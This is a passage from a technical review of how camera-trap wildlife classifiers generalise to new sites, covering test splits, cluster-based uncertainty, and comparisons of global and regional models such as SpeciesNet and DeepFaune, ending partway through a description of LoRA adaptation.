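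In an extreme case from Alsini's review, a team fine-tuned an insect detector on a published dataset from home-built camera traps. On that dataset's own test images, the detector had a mean average precision of 96.1% and a recall of 93%. The team then tested it on images from its own 27 grassland plots, keeping near-duplicate frames from appearing on both sides of the split. Mean average precision was 25.8% and recall was 29.1%. The team partly blamed the near-duplicates, but also a different mix of insects and the plants that had grown into the cameras' view. The 70-point gap therefore can't be attributed to near-duplicates alone, but it does show that the 96.1% score did not predict how well the detector would work in that grassland.

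Keeping bursts together can take some work. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*, a 2026 study, put all images of one class from the same device and day into the same subset, because insects that stop and start inside the device set off several videos each. Fergus could recover the time or sequence of capture from file names for only 38% of the images in his British archive. For the rest, he compared every pair of images using neural network features and a short code that barely changes when a picture changes slightly, and put close matches in the same subset. In a check, no near-copies appeared on opposite sides of the split, but 16% to 18% of the held-out images still had the same camera view as a training image. His split therefore tests the model on new visits, mostly to places it has already seen in training.

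How the data were split matters as much as the score, as an earlier British detector shows. Fergus and colleagues divided 48,165 labelled animals and objects at random within each class, and the detector's mean average precision was 0.984. They state that the test images came from the same sites and cameras as the training images and leave new sites to future work, so the score doesn't measure accuracy at new sites.

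### From iWildCam to SatoyamaCT

Public tests on new camera locations began with a 2018 competition. Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues write in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* that all earlier methods had used the same camera locations for training and testing. Their dataset had 292,732 images from 143 locations in the American Southwest. They randomly chose 70 locations for training, used five for tuning and kept the other 68 for testing. The task was only to decide whether an image contained an animal.

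A standard network had an accuracy of 74.1%. Ten teams entered, and the winner reached 93.4% by combining five networks. He also tried to remove location-specific features from the model, but this didn't help. Beery and colleagues estimated that up to 5% of the labels were wrong, which may explain part of the winner's remaining error.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models in changed conditions, includes a later version with 182 species. Its test set has 42,791 images from 48 cameras that supplied no training images, and its main score is macro-F1. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) uses this test set alongside 8,154 other images from the 243 training cameras. Researchers can therefore compare a model's scores at familiar and new cameras to estimate how much the score drops when a camera is moved. However, *WILDS* assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random, so a test camera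 may well have training cameras nearby, which makes the test score a weak guide to performance in an entirely new region.

In *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) trained on two of three regions, tested on the third, and repeated this for each region. Their dataset, SatoyamaCT, covers the Japanese countryside where farmland and forest mix, and where deer, wild boar and macaques damage crops. It has 12,642 cropped images, about three-quarters of them taken at night in infrared. For tests within a region, they kept all images taken within 120 seconds of one another on the same side of the split between training and test data.

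The table shows the percentage of image crops of five common species that a simple classifier identified correctly. The classifier used features from either BioCLIP, a biological image model, or DINOv2, a general-purpose one.

| Region held out | Format | BioCLIP features | DINOv2 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mie | Photographs | 83.9 | 97.5 |
| Shizuoka | Video | 81.6 | 95.5 |
| Wakayama | Video | 59.3 | 80.3 |

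The BioCLIP average is 75%, but none of the three regions had a result close to that. Better features improved results in all three, but Wakayama stayed 16 points below the average of the other two. Training methods designed for unfamiliar conditions didn't remove the gap either.

The reason for the gap is less clear. The Mie data were all photographs and the data from the other regions were all video, so changing the region sometimes also changed the format. When the team left out the photographs, accuracy was 53.1% in Wakayama and 83.6% in Shizuoka, so the format doesn't explain the gap. Differences in how common each species is may explain some of it, since raccoon dogs dominate in Mie, sika deer and macaques in Shizuoka, and sika deer and wild boar in Wakayama. The classifier labelled some of Wakayama's boar, hares and raccoon dogs as sika deer with scores of 0.97 to 0.99.

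Inoshita and colleagues also held out one camera position at a time within Wakayama. Accuracy with BioCLIP features ranged from 47.2% in a field to 76.0% at another position, a wider spread than between the three regions. A project that tested the classifier at only one or two cameras could have greatly overestimated or underestimated its accuracy. Three regions are also too few to predict the accuracy in a fourth.

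### How many studies test on new data

Of the 201 studies in Alsini's October 2026 review, 124 (62%) tested a model on something beyond its training data. Sixty-one held out whole sites, 39 used a different dataset, 15 used a later period and 9 held out cameras within a site. Another 61 studies used only a random split of the same data, and 16 reported neither kind of test. The yearly share of studies that tested beyond their training data has varied between 51% and 80% since 2020, with no upward trend. The share was about the same for systems in use in the field (42 of 70) and studies of archived images (69 of 114).

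The 62% figure probably overstates how many studies test what a user in a new region needs to know. Some studies in the "different dataset" group trained a new model on the second dataset, which tests the method but not the model that users would download. Some used photographs from the internet. However, practice may differ in the conference papers that Alsini left out, where computer scientists publish much of their work.

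The losses Alsini reports range from about six to nearly seventy points and are based on different measures, but several of the studies also show that results vary widely between places. A classifier for 88 European mammals and birds had a mean average precision of 97.9% in validation, 90.4% at a German site and 82.8% at a Polish one, where the pictures were poorer and the cameras lower. A filter for blank images correctly classified 77% to 96% of sequences at most unseen cameras, but only 42% at a camera exposed to wind.

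### Why 2,000 images can count as 96

Test results also look more certain than they are when all the images come from a few cameras. A classifier that mistakes a bush at one camera for a deer will probably do so in hundreds of images, but those errors count as only one piece of evidence about the classifier.

Statisticians describe this with the within-camera correlation, ρ. At 0, a correct label for one image is no evidence about the camera's other images, and at 1, the classifier gets all of a camera's images right or all of them wrong. The variance of a total over m images is the sum of their m variances, each σ², and of m(m − 1) covariances, each ρσ²:

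mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the m images were independent, the variance of their sum would be only mσ². The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, and dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a team labels 2,000 images, 100 from each of 20 cameras, and the classifier gets 85% right. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the effective sample is 2,000 / 20.8, or about 96 images. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n) on either side of the estimate. That is 1.6 percentage points for n = 2,000 and about 7 for n = 96, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 78% to 92%.

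The table shows what the team would gain from other ways of spending its time, with the same accuracy and the same ρ.

| Images labelled | Cameras | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 20 | 2.8 | 71 | 85% ± 8.3 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20.8 | 96 | 85% ± 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100.8 | 99 | 85% ± 7.0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4.8 | 417 | 85% ± 3.4 |

With 20 cameras and a within-camera correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20 / 0.2 = 100, however many images the team labels. Labelling 200 images therefore gives nearly the same overall precision as labelling 10,000, although a small sample may miss rare species. Spreading 2,000 images over 100 cameras instead of 20 about halves the width of the confidence interval.

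The value 0.2 is an assumption. It implies that accuracy varies between cameras with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points (√(0.2 × 0.85 × 0.15) = 0.16), which a team can check against its own first results.

A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole cameras, doesn't require a value of ρ. From 20 test cameras, a computer draws 20 at random with replacement, so some cameras appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the accuracy over all the images from the cameras it drew, then repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which still tends to be too narrow when there are very few cameras.

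Fergus shows how much a confidence interval can depend on the unit resampled. With the label lists matched, DeepFaune was 2.6 points more accurate than his own DeepFaune-UK on 20,212 British images. The 95% interval for that lead was 1.8 to 3.3 points when he resampled sequences of images, but −0.2 to 4.6 when he resampled the volunteers who had contributed them, as a stand-in for sites. The second is about three times as wide and includes zero, so DeepFaune may have no advantage at new sites.

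Inoshita and colleagues give a 95% interval of 58% to 61% for Wakayama, which is about the width expected if the region's 5,454 crops were independent. But the crops come from only a few camera positions with very different accuracies, so the true uncertainty is probably much larger.

Resampling is a problem for macro-F1 because a resample can leave out every image of a rare species. For this reason, *Accuracy on the Line* does not use it for the camera-trap test. Fergus used it but averaged over the species that remained in each resample. Muntjac and red squirrel had one sequence each, and each was missing from more than a third of his resamples.

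### The same argument among mapmakers

Ecologists who predict forest biomass or species ranges from satellite and climate data have a similar dispute about testing. Ploton and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, trained a model of forest biomass on an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. When they held out plots at random, the model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass. When they held out plots far from the training plots, it explained almost none. Neighbouring plots tend to have similar biomass, so a random test plot usually had a similar plot in the training set, much as a test photo can come from the same burst as a training photo.

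Wadoux and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is its average accuracy over a defined area, and most of that area may be close to a training plot. Testing only on distant plots then makes the map look worse than it is. In their experiment with biomass maps, random hold-outs came closer to the true error than spatial ones, although both methods gave poor estimates when the plots were strongly clustered. They recommend choosing test locations at random from the whole area to be mapped, which gives an unbiased estimate without assuming how similar neighbouring places are.

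The disagreement is largely about what a test should estimate. Ploton and colleagues' method suits predictions far from any data, while Wadoux and colleagues' suits estimating average accuracy across an area that can be sampled. A reserve considering an existing global model can follow Wadoux and colleagues, because it can test the model on randomly chosen cameras on its own land, none of which supplied training images. If it later trains the model on some of those cameras, it has to keep others for testing.

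Often nobody has local labels yet, and the only question is whether the new place resembles the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to calculate this for maps. They put each location's predictors, such as rainfall and elevation, on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the model. For a new location k, they then calculate a dissimilarity index:

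DIₖ = dₖ / d̄

Here dₖ is the distance from the location to the most similar training point, measured in predictor values, not kilometres, and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training points. If d̄ is 4, a location at distance 1 from its nearest training point has an index of 0.25, and one at distance 6 has an index of 1.5.

To set a limit, they calculate the same index for each training point, comparing it only with points outside its own cross-validation group. The limit is the largest of these values after they discard outliers. Locations with an index at or below the limit make up the model's area of applicability. In their simulations, the error inside this area was close to the cross-validation error, but the cross-validation error did not apply outside it.

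One could adapt the idea to classifiers by measuring distances between image features instead of rainfall values, but results from SatoyamaCT suggest this can be unreliable. Inoshita and colleagues used a similar distance, calculated from BioCLIP features, to separate species that were missing from training from those that weren't. It worked well in Mie, with an AUC of 0.953, but its AUC was 0.536, little better than guessing, in Wakayama, where the classifier also did worst. A large distance is a good reason to test a model before using it, but the test is still needed when the distance is small.

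### A test protocol

The first step is to state the decision that the labels will inform. For example, a woodland reserve in northern England that has only red squirrels might want an alert when a grey one arrives, so that it can send a trapper. Missing a grey squirrel would be much worse than a false alert, which takes someone a minute to check. Since one correct frame is enough for an alert, the reserve should measure accuracy per visit rather than per image.

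Decisions that depend on animal counts need a stricter measure. Alsini describes a detector in the Chernobyl exclusion zone that was 81.3% accurate per image at the cameras it was trained on. At twelve held-out cameras, it got both the species and the number of animals right in only 50.9% of whole events. The two figures can't be compared directly because both the cameras and the measure changed, but only the second accounts for counting errors.

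Next, the team lists the species it expects, including livestock, pets and likely new arrivals, and compares them with the model's labels. This shows which species the model lacks or groups together before anyone labels an image. The list also helps catch errors later. In Fergus's test, DeepFaune labelled two difficult British images "raccoon" and "chamois", although neither animal lives in Britain.

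The team then chooses cameras at random within each habitat, and includes images from every season, day and night. Inoshita and colleagues trained a classifier on daytime images of sika deer and found that it recognised 63% of the deer in night-time infrared images. A classifier trained on the night-time images recognised 75% of the deer in daytime images. A test that used only daytime images could therefore greatly overestimate a model's accuracy on nocturnal animals. The team also includes empty frames in their real proportion.

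A random sample may contain too few images of a rare species to measure the model's accuracy on it. If one image in 1,000 shows a grey squirrel, 2,000 random images will contain about two. The team can add every image that the model labels "grey squirrel", which is enough to calculate precision. To calculate recall, someone also has to search the images that the model gave other labels, starting with "red squirrel", for grey squirrels it missed. If this search overlooks any, the recall figure will be too high.

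People should label the test images without seeing the model's answers, because a suggested name is easy to accept. In SatoyamaCT, experts reviewed a model's suggestions for most of the video crops. They corrected 68% of the suggestions with confidence below 0.5 but only 1.15% of those at 0.9 or above. These figures fit two explanations: the confident suggestions may have been right, or the experts may have tended to trust them.

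A second expert independently labelled 1,000 of the crops. Where both experts named a species, they agreed 94.8% of the time. Across all categories, including "unknown" and "no animal", they agreed only 77.7% of the time. A classifier's measured accuracy means little above the rate at which experts agree.

Errors in the reference labels can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Fergus rechecked 48 of the 848 images that the reference labels marked as empty but DeepFaune-UK labelled as animals, and at least five contained an animal. Such disagreements are worth rechecking, but the team should also recheck some images where the model and the labels agree. Otherwise the corrections can only raise the model's score.

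The next check is for overlap with the training data. Fergus's test images came from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project separate from his own archive. He computed a code from each file's contents, which is the same for identical files, and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 test images (4.8%), from 25 of the 51 known contributors, were also in the archive. He removed every sequence that contained a copy and also reported results for 1,850 images from the 26 contributors with no copies. This method misses photographs that someone has resized or saved again. It also requires access to the training images, which developers often don't publish. For a reserve, the safest test images are its own, taken after the model's release and never uploaded to a platform that supplies training data.

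The team needs to choose thresholds on separate tuning images, from cameras that are not in the test. If it tries ten thresholds on the test images and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. The tuning images should also resemble the images the model will process. Fergus chose thresholds on 4,626 images from his archive, none of them empty, and applied the thresholds to the MammalWeb images. Accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 88.9%, and macro-F1 fell from 0.850 to 0.837.

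Settings tuned in other regions can make results worse. Inoshita and colleagues adjusted their classifier's confidence scores with a standard method that rescales them all by one number. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.047 to 0.021 in Mie and from 0.069 to 0.031 in Shizuoka, but grew from 0.088 to 0.147 in Wakayama. A team should therefore tune on cameras in its own region, even though this leaves fewer cameras for the test.

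The team reports precision and recall for each species, along with the number of images, visits and cameras each figure is based on. An average can make a model look better or worse than it is. DeepFaune-UK's macro-F1 was 0.991 on held-out crops from Fergus's own archive and 0.778 on the MammalWeb images, when he required the exact species. Muntjac and red squirrel, with three images each, scored zero. The average for the other twelve species is 0.91, so six of the 20,212 images account for 13 points of the 21-point drop. Estimating a recall of 85% for a species to within ten points either way takes about 49 independent visits by that species.

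Finally, the team needs a rule for acting on the results, and has to write it down before anyone runs the model. For the reserve, it could look like this:

| Result on the test cameras | Action |
| --- | --- |
| The whole 95% interval for recall is above 80%, with at most five false alerts a week | Accept the model, with a person checking each alert |
| The interval includes 80% | Label more visits, from more cameras, before deciding |
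| The whole interval is below 80%, or there are too many false alerts | Adapt the model with local images |
| There are no local images to train on, or the adapted model also fails | Reject the model |

Suppose the model finds 45 of 50 grey squirrel visits, a recall of 90%. Even if the visits are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Under the rule, the team has to collect more data, whereas a team without a rule would probably have accepted the model.

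A rule can also accept only some of a model's predictions. When Inoshita and colleagues kept only the most confident half, accuracy in Wakayama rose from 59.3% to 81.5%, and people could review the other half. The same step gave nearly 99% accuracy in Mie and Shizuoka, so a reserve in Wakayama that based its rule on either region would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy.

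## Global, regional and local models compared on the same images

Published scores for different classifiers usually come from different photographs, so they are a poor guide to which classifier is better. Three studies, from Britain, sub-Saharan Africa and Queensland, ran global and locally adapted models on the same images, and in each one the adapted model scored far higher. But SpeciesNet, the global model in the British and African tests, often recognised an animal and gave it a broader name than the scoring required, which counted as an error. Before choosing a regional model, a project needs to know how much of the gap comes from wrong names, broad names and missed animals.

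### Exact names and matched labels in Britain

Fergus ran SpeciesNet, the current version of DeepFaune (1.5.0) and his own DeepFaune-UK on the 20,212 MammalWeb photographs, which show 14 species. He had checked the photographs by hand. He set SpeciesNet's country filter to the United Kingdom. The table gives the percentage of images each model got right under two scoring rules.

| Model | Exact species required | DeepFaune's broader labels accepted |
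| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0 | 73.4 |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 56.5 | 91.4 |

DeepFaune scored 56.5%, close to its maximum possible score of about 61%. The maximum is this low because about 39% of the images show species for which the model has no exact label: grey squirrel, red squirrel, rabbit, horse, muntjac, pheasant, woodpigeon and carrion crow. These make up eight of the 14 species.

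When Fergus also accepted broader labels, such as "lagomorph" (the group of rabbits and hares) for a rabbit and "corvid" for a carrion crow, DeepFaune's score rose to 91.4%. DeepFaune-UK's stayed at 88.8%, because it rarely confused two species that share a DeepFaune label. DeepFaune would have been slightly better for a survey that only needs "squirrel", but unusable for one that needs "grey squirrel".

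SpeciesNet's errors have a different cause. It has labels for both squirrels and for the British birds in the test, but it often gave a broader group instead. It answered "rabbit and hare family" for 2,609 images, "cervidae family" (deer) for 2,264, "animal" for 734, "bird" for 653 and "mammal" for 506. The new scoring accepted the rabbit and hare label, which probably explains most of the rise from 59.0% to 73.4%. It rejected the deer label because DeepFaune separates several kinds of deer. If all of SpeciesNet's "cervidae", "animal", "bird" and "mammal" labels were correct, about 94% of its answers would have been right at some level. Its accuracy at finding and broadly recognising animals is therefore between 73% and 94%, depending on how broad an answer the user accepts.

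Missed animals explain little of the British results. SpeciesNet gave some kind of animal label to 98.2% of the images that contained an animal, compared with 99.4% for DeepFaune-UK and 96.5% for DeepFaune.

SpeciesNet also did better than DeepFaune-UK in some categories, with an F1 of 0.928 compared with 0.763 for cats, and 0.920 compared with 0.803 for empty images. The result for empty images needs some caution because Fergus first sorted the photographs with MegaDetector v5a, the detector inside SpeciesNet, and treated frames in which it found nothing as empty. He then corrected the labels by hand, but the initial sorting still favoured SpeciesNet.

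Two kinds of error account for more than half of DeepFaune-UK's mistakes. It labelled 848 empty images as animals and 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species that doesn't appear in the test. DeepFaune also has a fallow deer label but used it only six times. Fergus suggests that a longer list of local species gives a model more ways to be wrong at sites it wasn't trained on. One would expect this with similar species, such as these two deer.

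### New sites, a newer base model and less training data

DeepFaune's 2.6-point lead over DeepFaune-UK on matched labels was already uncertain when Fergus resampled the volunteers, and it disappeared on the 1,850 images from contributors with no known photographs in his training archive. DeepFaune-UK got 90.5% of these right, DeepFaune 89.9% and SpeciesNet 79.1%. The subset is too small to show whether DeepFaune-UK or DeepFaune is better, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.9 points in DeepFaune's favour to 4.5 points in DeepFaune-UK's. DeepFaune-UK did no worse on this subset than on the full test, which suggests that training at some of the same sites didn't inflate its score much.

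DeepFaune 1.5.0 also builds on a newer Meta model, DINOv3, whereas Fergus had fine-tuned DeepFaune-UK from an older DeepFaune that builds on DINOv2. He repeated the training from the newer DeepFaune, with the same crops and settings, and called the result version 1.3.

Version 1.3 scored 90.6%, a gain of 1.8 points (95% interval 1.4 to 2.2) and 0.8 points behind DeepFaune on matched labels. The number of roe deer labelled as fallow deer fell from 407 to 126. The number of empty images given an animal name stayed at 848 because both versions use the same detector and neither classifier has a label for an empty crop. Version 1.3 labelled 242 images as muntjac, up from 91 with version 1.2, and all 242 labels were wrong. Of those images, 203 showed roe deer.

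On the 1,850 images from separate contributors, the two DeepFaune versions scored within 0.1 points of each other, so the newer base model may not help at every new site. The newer version also takes larger input images and may have trained on more data, so its gain on the full test may not come from DINOv3 alone.

Fergus then measured how much training data the British model needed. He retrained version 1.2 on random subsets of the crops, three times for each subset size, each time with a different random seed for the model's starting values and the order of the images. The table gives averages over the three runs, with standard deviations for accuracy.

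| Training crops | Accuracy, matched labels (%) | Macro-F1, matched labels | Training time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,270 | 88.7 ± 0.5 | 0.838 | 22 |
| 10,681 | 88.8 ± 1.0 | 0.843 | 21 |
| 21,360 | 88.2 ± 1.8 | 0.838 | 31 |
| 42,719 | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 0.839 | 44 |

Using a tenth of the data, or about 150 crops per class on average, gave practically the same result as using all of it. When Fergus repeated the smallest and largest runs from the newer DeepFaune, accuracy was 90.1% and 90.3% respectively, although macro-F1 was about 0.01 lower with less data.

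This is much less data than earlier work suggested was needed. In the Alberta test by Schneider and colleagues, the network often missed species with fewer than 500 training images. But that network started from a general picture collection, while Fergus started from DeepFaune, which had already trained on European wildlife. DeepFaune had a label for 13 of the 14 test species, though some labels covered a whole group, so fine-tuning mostly had to split or rename groups it could already recognise. The exception was the muntjac, which none of the British versions identified.

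The result also doesn't mean that 150 photographs from one camera would be enough. Fergus drew each subset at random from an archive that he and his partners had collected over a decade at many sites, so even the smallest subset included many different backgrounds. The figure of 150 is also an average. The subsets kept each species' share of the archive, so the rarest classes had far fewer photographs. Only 12 species had more than three test images, so the experiment can't show how well the small subsets worked for classes such as pine marten or capercaillie.

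### Broad names and missed animals in Africa

In his African study, Fergus tested DeepFaune-SSA, a classifier for sub-Saharan animals that he had trained on 52,292 images. The test images came from three public collections that had supplied no training data, covering savanna in Kenya's Maasai Mara, desert in Namibia and woodland at Nkhotakota in Malawi. He took at most 1,000 images of each species from each collection, which gave 31,131 in all. The main comparison uses the 27,678 images of species that DeepFaune-SSA could name exactly.

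The regional model named 90.1% of the images correctly. SpeciesNet, with its country filter set for each collection, named 53.0% correctly. Fergus also tested YOLOv10x and YOLO26x, two single-stage detectors, which find and name animals in one step. He had trained both on the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA, and they scored 55.6% and 54.7%. The table divides the images by type of error, using Fergus's figures, and its percentages are approximate.

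| Outcome (% of images) | DeepFaune-SSA | SpeciesNet | YOLOv10x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right species | 90 | 53 | 56 |
| Right, but broader than species | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Wrong name | 8 | 11 | 21 |
| No animal found or no usable label | 2 | 4 | 23 |

Most of the 37-point gap between DeepFaune-SSA and SpeciesNet arises because SpeciesNet gives some animals a correct but broad name, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. With full credit for these names, SpeciesNet would score about 85%, five points behind the regional model. A project that wants to remove empty frames and sort the rest for review would lose little by using SpeciesNet, but a ranger who needs alerts for one species would lose more.

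SpeciesNet named a species in 57% of images and was right in 93.6% of those. DeepFaune-SSA was right in about 92% of the images in which it found an animal. SpeciesNet named a species only when its score was high enough, while DeepFaune-SSA had to name every animal it found, so these figures don't show that SpeciesNet is more accurate when it names a species. A fair comparison would use the 57% of images on which each model was most confident.

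YOLOv10x failed for a different reason. It found no animal in almost a quarter of the images, including 847 of spotted hyenas, and misidentified the animal in another fifth. YOLO26x, a newer design, did no better. All three regional models had the same training data, so the difference probably comes from how they use it. DeepFaune-SSA, the most accurate system in the test, is partly global because the globally trained MegaDetector finds the animal and DeepFaune-SSA only has to name it in the cropped image.

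SpeciesNet did worst in Malawi, where it identified 34.2% of the images correctly, compared with 89.7% for DeepFaune-SSA. Across the three countries, SpeciesNet identified no more than 22% of the roan antelope, aardvark, helmeted guineafowl, rhinoceroses or common duiker. Fergus accepted the family name for rhinoceroses, so strict scoring doesn't explain the low figure for them.

DeepFaune-SSA's mistakes were mostly between similar animals, often at night. It labelled 93 impala as common duiker, 90 spotted hyenas as jackals, 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 eland as bongo. The test images contain no giant pangolins or bongo.

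### The score of 0.133 in the Wet Tropics

The gap looks even larger in Queensland. Alsini's review includes a study that fine-tuned a global classifier on 15 species of the Australian Wet Tropics and tested it in areas that had supplied no training images. The fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 0.909, compared with 0.839 for a local model trained from scratch and 0.133 for the unmodified global service.

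The model is probably the one that WildObs, the Wildlife Observatory of Australia, describes as a version of SpeciesNet fine-tuned on about 30,000 images. WildObs started from 2,184,664 images of 121 species, taken during 454 camera deployments, and selected the 15 most common classes, including the southern cassowary, feral pig, musky rat-kangaroo and human.

The global model's low score of 0.133 in Queensland is not comparable with the others, Alsini notes, because that model chose from its full label list. The fine-tuned model chose among 15 answers, and every test image showed one of them. If the global model is SpeciesNet, it chose among about 2,500 labels, with none for the musky rat-kangaroo, so its F1 for that species had to be zero. A cautious answer such as "marsupial" would also count as an error.

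The way the average is calculated could lower the score further. When common software calculates macro-F1, it includes any label that the model used, even if no test image shows that species. Such a label has an F1 of zero. Suppose that a model scores a respectable 0.80 on each of the 15 species but also uses 75 other labels at least once, perhaps for only one image each. The average over all 90 labels is then

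15 × 0.80 / 90 = 0.133

The match with the reported score is a coincidence, and Alsini doesn't report which classes the study averaged over. But the example shows that a model with a macro-F1 of 0.133 doesn't necessarily get most images wrong. For a fair comparison, the researchers could have compared the two models' scores only on the local species that are on the global model's list.

The comparison between the two local models, one fine-tuned and one trained from scratch, is fairer because both chose among the same 15 classes. The fine-tuned model scored 0.070 higher on average, but the result is less clear than the averages suggest, because the from-scratch model's score varied by ±0.171 between runs with different random seeds. Some of those runs probably came close to the fine-tuned model, and others fell far below it. A project that trains only once can't tell which kind of run it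 got, which is a good reason in itself to start from an existing model.

The fine-tuned model's macro-F1 was 0.964 on images from the same camera deployments as its training data, so it lost only 0.055 in the new areas. This is the smallest drop in Alsini's comparison of six systems tested beyond their training data. However, a version with 15 classes has no label for more than 100 of the species in the original collection, and the test doesn't measure how often it mislabels those animals as a common species.

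A regional model can also be unsuitable for parts of its own country. According to Anschau and colleagues, the Australian Wildlife Conservancy released a classifier for 135 mainland species in February 2026, but none of its training data came from Tasmania, so it was a doubtful choice for their survey of King Island, Tasmania.

### Regional classifiers for tropical forests

Adding labels can also make a regional model more useful without making it more accurate on the species it already covered. In *DeepForestVisionV2*, Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2026) expanded a classifier for African tropical forests from 35 classes to 64. The original was designed for ground-level cameras in closed forest. Projects had since begun placing cameras on riverbanks, in clearings and at park edges, where labels such as "bird" and "monkey" were too broad and goats and cattle had no label.

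The new model was trained on about 1.5 million photographs and 243,354 videos. On crops from held-out cameras in several countries, its accuracy was 86% and its macro-F1 was 0.82. Magaldi and colleagues compared it with the original on three sets of videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda. They scored the original at its own level of detail, so "monkey" counted as correct for a red colobus.

| Videos from Kibale | Number | Original, 35 classes: accuracy (%) | New model, 64 classes: accuracy (%) |
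| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest interior | 17,899 | 89 | 89 |
| Riverbanks | 1,016 | 73 | 72 |
| Park edge | 146 | 62 | 86 |

In the forest interior, the new model was as accurate as the original and gave more specific names. The benefit is less certain on the riverbanks, where the longer list of labels lets the model name birds, hippopotamuses and otters, but not yet reliably. The new labels there had an F1 of 0.53 for birds and 0.44 for hippopotamuses and otters, based on only 35 videos in total.

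Most of the 24-point gain at the park edge comes from the goat label. The original model could not identify goats, which appeared in 50 of the 146 videos, so it could have scored at most 66%. Magaldi and colleagues also used these videos to test an alarm for primates that raid crops. The original model raised 93 correct alarms and 11 false ones caused by goats, and missed three primate visits. The new model raised 91 correct alarms and no false ones, but missed five visits. It is probably better for a village that has to send someone out for each alarm, despite missing two more visits.

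The Uganda tests are weak evidence of accuracy in new regions, because the same project in Kibale supplied 165,942 of the training videos, about two-thirds of the total. Magaldi and colleagues kept the test videos out of training, but the model had trained on many others from this forest. They also cite an earlier comparison on videos from Kibale, in which the original model was more accurate than SpeciesNet by 37.7%, Zamba by 13.1% and Mbaza, a photo classifier for African forests, by 45.0%. These figures don't separate wrong names from broad ones, and broad names made up most of SpeciesNet's gap in Fergus's African test.

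Zampetti, Santini and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing TropiCam-AI*, present a regional classifier for tree-dwelling mammals and birds in the American tropics. They describe it as "taxonomically flexible", so like SpeciesNet it isn't limited to species names. Comparing a classifier's labels with a country's species list can miss the need for a canopy model, because a classifier can have a label for a monkey but have trained mostly on images from cameras near the ground.

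### How the tests favoured the regional models

Fergus built DeepFaune-UK and DeepFaune-SSA, and he designed and ran the tests. He reports results unfavorable to his models, including that DeepFaune scored higher on matched labels, but several of his choices probably raised his models' scores.

The choice of species matters most. For the British test, Fergus kept only the 14 MammalWeb species that DeepFaune-UK has a label for. This removed 3,411 of 25,051 photographs (14%), most of which DeepFaune-UK could not have named correctly. The African test likewise used only animals that match a DeepFaune-SSA class. In a real survey, cameras also photograph species missing from a regional model's list, and a global model with over 2,000 labels is more likely to include them. The tests therefore measure how well the regional models name the species they were built for, where they should have the largest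 advantage.

Fergus also used the British test images to choose a detector. MegaDetector v6 found about 97% of the animals in them, compared with 84% for a detector he had fine-tuned, so he used MegaDetector. He didn't choose the other models' detectors this way. This probably had little effect on the final comparison, but it means the test was not completely independent of his model's design.

The comparison could also be biased in SpeciesNet's favor, because SpeciesNet may have trained on some of the test images. The images are public, and SpeciesNet trained partly on public collections. Fergus checked that DeepFaune-SSA had not trained on any of the African test images, but he didn't check SpeciesNet's training data.

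The African test also contains no empty images, so it can't show how often DeepFaune-SSA names an animal that isn't there. In the British test, DeepFaune-UK named an animal in 29.7% of empty frames. This is a rough guide to DeepFaune-SSA, because both models use the same version of MegaDetector at the same confidence threshold. If DeepFaune-SSA named animals in empty frames at the same rate, then in a survey of 1,000 images, 700 of them empty, it would name about 270 of the 300 animals correctly and 25 wrongly, and give species names to about 208 empty frames. Only 270 of its 503 species labels (54%) would be right, although its accuracy on images with animals would still be 90%.

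## Adapting a global model with local data

The British, African and Queensland tests compared finished models. A project that wants its own model has to decide how much of an existing one to change and how many images to label. Labelling usually takes more effort than training. DeepFaune-UK trained in under an hour, but Fergus and his partners had spent a decade collecting the archive it was trained on.

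### From a new threshold to a new model

The table lists the main ways to adapt a model, from cheapest to dearest.

| Method | What changes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New threshold | The score at which the software accepts a label | Can't correct a wrong label |
| New last layer | The layer that turns image features into species scores | Can't separate species whose features look alike |
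| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Small additions to layers throughout the network | Can learn less from a very large local dataset |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight in the network | Can overwrite what the model already knew |
| Training from scratch | Every weight, starting from random values | Needs the most labels |

Changing a confidence threshold takes some labelled local images but no training. It helps when a model's correct labels score lower at the new site than before. If the model correctly labels most local badgers with scores of about 0.7, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 keeps those labels, along with any wrong ones that score between 0.6 and 0.8. In Fergus's British test, tuning the thresholds raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

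A project can also keep a classifier's earlier layers and train only a new last layer on the features (embeddings) they produce, as with the small sound classifiers built on BirdNET. With 1,000 features and 30 species, the new layer has about 30,000 weights to train. But if the features don't distinguish two species, the new layer can't either.

LoRA changes the features as well, but only within limits. Much of a network consists of large grids of weights. LoRA leaves each grid W as it is, trains two thin grids, A and B, and adds their product:

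W′ = W + BA

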